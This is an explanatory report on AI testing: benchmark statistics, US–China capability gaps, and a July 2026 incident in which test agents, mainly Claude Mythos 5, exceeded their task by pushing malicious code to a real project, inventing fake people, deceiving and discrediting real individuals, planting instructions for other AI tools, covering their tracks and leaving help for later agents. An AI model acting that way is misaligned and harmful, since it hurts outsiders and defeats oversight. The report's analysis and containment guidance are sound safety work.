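A safety tester nearly always wants generalised accuracy, since an attacker will not use only the laboratory's questions. Benchmark accuracy is useful for checking whether an update has changed a model's performance on the same test. One run per question is not enough to calculate benchmark accuracy properly, because the tester cannot tell which answers were lucky.

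Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three public benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each tested model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as item response theory does. This method usually gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages do, but only if its extra assumptions about the questions hold.

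The method can also separate two kinds of inconsistency. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 per cent. On questions about simple tables, the models' success depended more on the question, while on logic puzzles their answers to the same question varied more from run to run. In a hacking test, a second try would not help a model that always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks, but it would raise the success rate to 96 per cent for a model with an 80 per cent chance on every task.

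### AISI's hierarchical method

AISI has its own statistical package for results that come in groups, called HiBayES. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use hierarchical Bayesian models, which assume that related groups of tasks have similar but not identical success rates. The estimate for each group therefore draws partly on the results from the others, which is called partial pooling. In a simplified form,

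estimate = w × (group's own score) + (1 − w) × (average of all groups)

where w rises towards 1 as the group's own results accumulate. Suppose a model fails all three attempts at one kind of task, while its average elsewhere is 60 per cent. If w is 0.3 after three attempts, the estimate is 42 per cent. This is more believable than zero, since three failures could easily be bad luck.

The method also stops a large group of questions from dominating the result. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its success rates at 47 and 84 per cent respectively. Averaging over all the questions would give 78 per cent, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is about 65 per cent, midway between the two rates, which is a fair summary only if both skills matter equally.

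In safety work, partial pooling could hide an unusual and dangerous skill. If a model succeeds in all three attempts at a dangerous task but averages 10 per cent on the other tasks, the same formula gives an estimate of 37 per cent for the dangerous one. That may be the best guess, but a laboratory should report the three successes and run the task again.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can be misleading when there is too little data. A model that testers ran only five times might have an interval from 10 to 90 per cent, which would contain almost any other model's interval even if the two differed in ability.

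Intervals are most useful when a score is close to a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25 per cent warning threshold, where a score of 24.9 per cent is hardly safer than 25.1. If a model scores 20 out of 100, the usual interval runs from 12 to 28 per cent, so testers cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If a framework is meant to avoid missing a danger, testers should compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold.

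However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for weak elicitation. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. Running it 1,000 times at the smaller budget would give an interval of roughly 4 to 6 per cent, so the tester could be confident that the model was below the 25 per cent line, even though it would exceed that line at the larger budget.

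## Comparing Chinese and American models

Officials often ask how many months Chinese AI models are behind American ones. No single benchmark can measure that gap, because a Chinese model may match American ones in mathematics and be far behind in hacking. CAISI, the US centre, puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, then looks for the date when American models reached the Chinese model's level. AISI makes a narrower comparison of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. The two comparisons overlap because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

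### One scale for many benchmarks

CAISI borrows from item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI (2026) used the method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and gave the results in points. On that scale,

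P(success) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(ability − difficulty)/200))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success, so a model 200 points above the task's difficulty has odds of 3 to 1 (75 per cent), and one 400 points above it has odds of 9 to 1 (90 per cent).

The evaluation's appendix gives the same curve without the point scale. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The tripling of the odds per 200 points comes from the caption of a graph, and implies that one unit of θ is about 182 points. CAISI's later reports define the scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points, whereas tripling every 200 points gives a ninefold increase. The 3 is evidently the square root of ten, rounded. With the unrounded figure,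 the two examples become 76 and 91 per cent.

The method can compare models tested on different tasks. Suppose model A solves half of an easy set of tasks and model B solves half of a hard set. Model C solves 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 25 per cent of the hard ones. This places C 400 points above the easy set and 200 below the hard set, so the sets are 600 points apart. Since A is level with the easy set and B is level with the hard set, B is 600 points ahead of A, although both solve half of their tasks.

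With real data, a computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predictions fit the results as closely as possible. CAISI gives each subject equal weight in the fit, so the only abstract reasoning test counts for as much as all the mathematics tests together. The method also uses one number to describe a model's ability, which is a rough approximation. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of the problems in one mathematics competition but only about 32 per cent of CAISI's hacking puzzles.

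### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published the evaluation on 1 May 2026. It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The closest American match to the DeepSeek model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

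DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Chance cannot explain such a large disagreement with CAISI. The margin of error on the DeepSeek score was 28 points, which is about two weeks of progress at the rate American models had been improving (roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5). A faulty installation is also unlikely, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores. Most of the difference must come from the choice of tests.

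CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI next assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places it level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed American models by about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

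Some of Chinese developers' apparent two-month gain since the DeepSeek evaluation may come from changes in CAISI's tests. The July list has no test of abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 79 per cent. It adds ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI had a program search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI's tests of the model's safeguards had mixed results.

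Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only a few tests, all in cybersecurity.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
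|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. The institutes assessed only the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

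The institutes placed Kimi K3 on the common scale using ExploitBench alone, so its position is much less certain than those of the other models. They did not convert that position into months. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones in AISI's earlier testing, which suggests that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on that test.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

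CAISI's cybersecurity assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet in that field (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

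It is less clear how close this brought GLM-5.3 to the American models. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say its ability to build complete attacks is similar to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and that would put the gap at about four months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

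But Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still finds a gap of six to seven months. Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into an index, whereas Anthropic compared only one skill, so both findings may be right.

GLM-5.3 is still unreliable in longer attacks. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but a model that finishes long attacks only occasionally isn't yet as useful to an attacker as one that does so reliably.

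### Why the estimates differ

AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier at hacking. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Set beside CAISI's results, the estimates look like this:

| Model | Tester | Subject | Closest match | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
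| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All its domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The choice of subject explains much of the spread. In cybersecurity, CAISI and AISI used different tasks but matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also put it in a similar range to Opus 4.6. Three testers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so the four-month figure for short tasks is fairly reliable.

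DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap on long attacks is wider than AISI's headline range. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on narrow tasks suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the wider gap on long attacks does appear in AISI's results. AISI gives that gap less weight because it has only a few simulated networks.

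Two testers with identical scores could still report different gaps, because there is more than one way to convert scores into months. Suppose American models score 700 at the start of January, 800 in April and 1,200 in July, and a Chinese model scores 800 in August. Matching the Chinese model to the American model with the closest score gives a gap of four months. A straight line fitted to the three American scores reaches 800 in late February, which makes the gap just over five months. AISI matches individual models. CAISI does too, but it also draws trend lines through each country's best models, and it concluded from them in May that the American lead tends to be about eight months.

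The gap in ability can also widen while the delay in months shrinks. If American models improve by 50 points a month and Chinese models are eight months behind, the gap is 400 points. If American progress then speeds up to 100 points a month and the delay falls to five months, the gap grows to 500 points. Something like this may have happened in 2026. AISI measured a shorter delay than in 2025, but that spring's American models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

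The measured gap also depends on the date of the test. Testers usually assess a Chinese model when it is new, and the gap then grows until the next Chinese release. A developer that releases a model every two months will look closer to the frontier, on average, than one that releases an equally good model once a year.

None of these figures accounts for price. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be 97 per cent. But repetition would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

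Older models can already do harm. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

### Who chose the questions?

Public leaderboards often show a much smaller gap. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, and its *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the Chinese model, made by Z.ai, 60 points. The American models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63 and 61, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

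In April 2026, a White House memorandum argued that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and that the copies only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, replies that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently held. Lebovic concedes that high public scores alone would fit the White House's account, but cites GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as evidence of real ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes having had similar doubts about whether Chinese models were as good as they looked, but observes that American companies still cannot establish a clear lead despite having far greater resources.

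CAISI argues for using its own tests because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. The answers to a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model's score then partly measures memory. Item response theory doesn't correct for this, so a model that has memorised the answers to hard questions will appear to have high ability.

CAISI therefore uses two tests that it considers uncontaminated: PortBench, its own unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro seem at first to support CAISI's suspicion of public tests.

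| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 79% | – | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 78% | 41% | 44% |

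DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 on the first two tests and more than 30 points behind on the others. Contamination is probably not the main reason for this difference. The hacking puzzles are public, yet they show the widest gap. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, also drops from 73 per cent on the public software test to 41 on the private one, almost exactly as the DeepSeek model does. The tests with large gaps seem to require something that only the strongest models have, whether or not the questions are public.

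The smaller gaps partly reflect how people read percentages. On GPQA-Diamond, a model that scores 96 per cent has odds of 24 to 1 of answering correctly, while a model that scores 90 per cent has odds of 9 to 1, although the two scores look close. The difference is roughly 180 points on CAISI's scale. An index that averages percentages will hide such differences as its tests become too easy.

CAISI's choice of tests is still open to criticism. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the DeepSeek results, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. That doesn't show that the set was balanced, and CAISI's mandate includes promoting American AI. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to judge for themselves. CAISI could address much of this criticism by letting an institute in another country hold some of the private tests and run them on both American and Chinese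 models.

Private test questions are also better hidden from some developers than from others. CAISI runs the open-weight Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the questions left its computers. There is no sign that either company trained on the questions, but a sceptical reader in Beijing would want to know what prevents them from doing so.

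Developers' own tests have different weaknesses. On ExploitBench, Z.ai credits a model with every milestone it reaches in any of three rounds, according to the company's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Under this rule, a model that reaches a milestone in 40 per cent of independent rounds has a 78 per cent chance of receiving credit for it. The rule is fair for ranking models if everyone follows it, but its scores aren't comparable with those from a single round.

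Safeguards can distort a comparison even more. CAISI tested the closed American models' capabilities with their outer filters switched off. A company that tests a rival's public version may record a refusal as a failure, which would make the American models look weaker at hacking than they are. CAISI also made some effort to show GLM-5.2 at its best, using Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

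### How Shanghai AI Laboratory ranks the same countries' models

Shanghai AI Laboratory also runs Chinese and American models through the same tests, but it ranks them separately for each risk and does not calculate a gap between the countries.

In the laboratory's February 2026 report, the two models most capable at hacking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were both American. Sonnet 4.5 was about four months old when the laboratory stopped adding models, so the result fits the American and British finding that Chinese models were several months behind. The true gap may have been larger, because the laboratory could access the closed American models only through their public interfaces, with safeguards on.

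Neither country's models were consistently safer in the laboratory's behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the tests of agents with records of past work, but an older American model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest escape rate in the self-replication test, higher than China's DeepSeek-V3.

CAISI and AISI, with different tests and different interests, also found American models ahead. Their agreement is a better reason to believe the hacking ranking than the fact that a Chinese laboratory reported it. In a report on risk, a high hacking score is also a warning about the model, so a laboratory that wanted to favour Chinese developers would have little reason to hide American models' high scores.

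## Keeping tests contained, and what happened when they were not

Testers normally run an AI agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. A human hacker would download tools, read manuals online and write to people, so testers who deny a model all of this may underestimate its abilities. But if they allow it, the agent can affect outsiders who never agreed to take part. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* noted in 2025 that this problem grows as models improve.

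A short trial is unlikely to reveal a rare danger. If an agent harms an outsider in 1 per cent of runs, ten trial runs will probably pass without incident, but 122 runs have about a 71 per cent chance of including at least one harmful run. AISI ran an evaluation of that size in July 2026, and the agents in it targeted real people.

### The July incident

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, so it ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network.

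The agents worked on virtual machines cut off from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI did not tell the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. It had not thought such instructions necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the task's scope.

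Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed the code as a change, and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions for other people's AI tools. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

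Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent used another false account to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the change. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts,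 and later agents found and used them.

### Discovery and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun on a Saturday and general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until the following Tuesday. AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, discovery might have taken much longer.

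AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. It disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's agents did not need to escape, because AISI had allowed the internet access. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI models did need to escape.

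Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the developers' incidents were publicity stunts for powerful new products. That explanation doesn't fit AISI well, because it sells no models and had to admit that its controls were weak.

AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. Giving an agent a nearly impossible task and open internet access encourages it to look for a way around the rules. But the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

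### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A cyber range can include simulated people, so Mythos 5 could have mistaken real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack without an internet connection.

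An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

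The extra evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay.

Explicitly telling the model not to attack had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with this instruction, the model attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three attacks, which are a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to contain an agent. But the instruction stopped most of the attacks and is easy to add, so a laboratory should still include one. A laboratory would normally put it in the prompt, where its effect might be different.

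The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its goal of completing the task influenced its conclusions about what was real. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have pointed in both directions.

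Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability probably isn't the explanation. Momentum may be part of it, though, because each replay began with a summary of an attack already under way, and a model may continue an inherited plan without reconsidering it. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, which fits either explanation. AISI has little information about how Anthropic trained the model, so it cannot establish the cause.

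Of the seven models that AISI replayed, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model about its ethics is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do during a difficult task.

### GPT-6 Astra and the wider simulations

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, it gave the agent a permitted target and a record of failed attempts, then measured whether the agent would attack an outside party. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues reported the size of the difference in October.

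| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
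| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack.

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It attacked in 32 per cent of runs, and only 11 per cent lacked such a statement, so well over half of its attacks must have come in runs where it had noticed the simulation. It might behave better on the real internet. But the attacks still broke the rules of the task, and Mythos 5 had called real people simulated in July. AISI therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says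 that nothing is real.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI. The company confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope in nine runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

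XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI's results do not settle the matter. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI is right not to credit training with the whole improvement, although some of it may well be real.

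The two teams discussed their findings with each other, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records. This probably made both assessments more accurate but less independent. AISI is also sharing the records with METR for an outside review.

### AISI's repairs

AISI had promised to tighten internet controls, monitor tests live and improve test design before resuming its highest-risk tests. It had made these changes by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing.

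Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Staff must now justify each connection, and the cyber ranges have finer controls over what an agent can reach. A list of approved websites would not be enough, because a site that offers useful software may also let an agent contact the people who wrote it, as GitHub did in July. A laboratory can avoid the problem by copying the tools into the test network beforehand and running the test offline, but a missing tool can then lower the model's score.

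Live monitoring is meant to flag or block a forbidden action as it happens. The monitor should not rely only on the agent's written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable. In AISI's incident, network traffic revealed what the agent was doing.

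AISI's designers now have to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do in that case. They also check that each task is described correctly and that the intended solution works. That check is difficult for a test like Zero Energy, which has no planted solution. Such a test needs stricter containment because the agent may spend days looking for a solution.

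The institute has also changed how it makes risk decisions during evaluations. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Requiring staff to justify access for each test should make the same mistake less likely, provided that someone can refuse it.

AISI describes all this as the first phase. In August it began auditing past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour, and when it resumed work in October, some tests were still on hold. Another unfinished task is to make simulations more realistic, so that AISI can compare models such as GPT-6 Astra with models that are less aware of being tested. Containment makes this harder, because each service that testers replace with an imitation gives the model another chance to notice the test.

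### What an agent can learn inside a sandbox

An agent cut off from the outside can still learn about its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which it put an agent built with OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

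This weakens a test in two ways. An agent that knows it is inside a safety institute has good reason to suspect a test, and may change its behaviour as a result. It also has information that would help it deceive a particular staff member if it found a way to send a message. Testers can reduce both risks by removing names, project labels and old records from the machines an agent uses.

AISI also tests the sandboxes themselves. In March it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers, a common way of isolating software on a shared computer. A laboratory can run it on each new model before giving the model more dangerous tasks.

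### Preparing for the next incident

In autumn 2026, CAISSI published guidance on this subject, which NIST lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Readiness covers what a laboratory prepares in advance, such as alarms, a way to shut everything down and a list of people to call, and response covers what it does once something has gone wrong. By these definitions, AISI's readiness in July was poor, because the alarm came days late, but its response was good, because it contained the agents within an hour of the alarm.

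It is sensible for CAISSI to include training, because developers often train agents by having them attempt tasks with real tools a very large number of times. If an agent did something harmful once in 100,000 attempts, ten million attempts would produce about 100 harmful actions. Somewhat reassuringly, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 481 million records, including training records, after its own incidents and found no further cases as severe.

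Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, has published advice for the senior staff who authorise tests of AI hacking ability. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practising emergency shutdown. It also advises against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI's replays support that advice.

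### A checklist before a high-risk test

Before a high-risk test, a laboratory could work through the following steps, most of which come from AISI's lessons or the Australian advice.

1. Write down what the test is meant to measure, and check whether an offline version could measure it.
2. List how the agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection, and who outside the laboratory could suffer.
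3. Copy the software the agent needs into the test network. If it still needs an outside connection, have someone who is not running the test approve it, with a time limit.
4. Remove staff names and project records from the test machines, and give the agent only accounts that expire quickly and that staff can cancel at once.
5. Solve the task by the intended route and read the prompt for mistakes. If nobody knows whether a solution exists, tighten the other controls.
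6. Tell the agent which people and systems are off limits, but plan as if it will ignore the instruction.
7. Set up a live monitor that watches the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. Stage a forbidden action to see whether the monitor catches it.
8. Clear files, accounts and messages between runs, so that one agent cannot leave anything for the next.
9. Rehearse the shutdown and time it. Someone with the authority to stop the test should be on duty whenever agents are running, including at weekends.
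10. Record which runs have network access and keep their full records. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident because it overlooked some runs with internet access.
11. Agree who will contact the model's developer, the national cybersecurity agency and anyone affected, and who will decide when to tell the public.
12. Repeat these steps for every more capable model, even if the test itself has not changed.

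## Joint tests and shared research across borders

A government that reads a foreign laboratory's report needs to know how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the way the laboratory tested it. Members of the Network, the international group of testing institutes, have studied this by testing the same models together. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member, but its scientists meet many of the same people elsewhere.

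The Network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each strand, unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the leaks and fraud strand |
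| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking puzzles | Agents handling private data and fraud, hacking puzzles |
| American role | Co-leader | Comments on the hacking results | Not listed |

### One model, three scores

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model from Meta on three public benchmarks. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. They wanted to see whether three laboratories would get the same results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

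At first, the three teams' scores differed on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent, Britain's 94.8 and America's 96.4, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams then shared their code and read one another's records. They traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's answers and to the way their programs extracted the final number from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

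The reading test includes some questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether the model invents answers. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent the most time on its prompt, and the model scored 82.7 with it, compared with 77.5 with Singapore's prompt and 73.3 with the British one. The margins of error were only 0.3 points for the American score and 0.4 for the British, although the two scores were 9.4 points apart. Those margins cover chance variation within one set-up but not differences between set-ups. If the US centre and Shanghai AI Laboratory reported scores five points apart on the same benchmark, the difference could come entirely from their prompts.

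The US institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples showed their reasoning in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The second exercise examined language more closely.

### Do safeguards survive translation?

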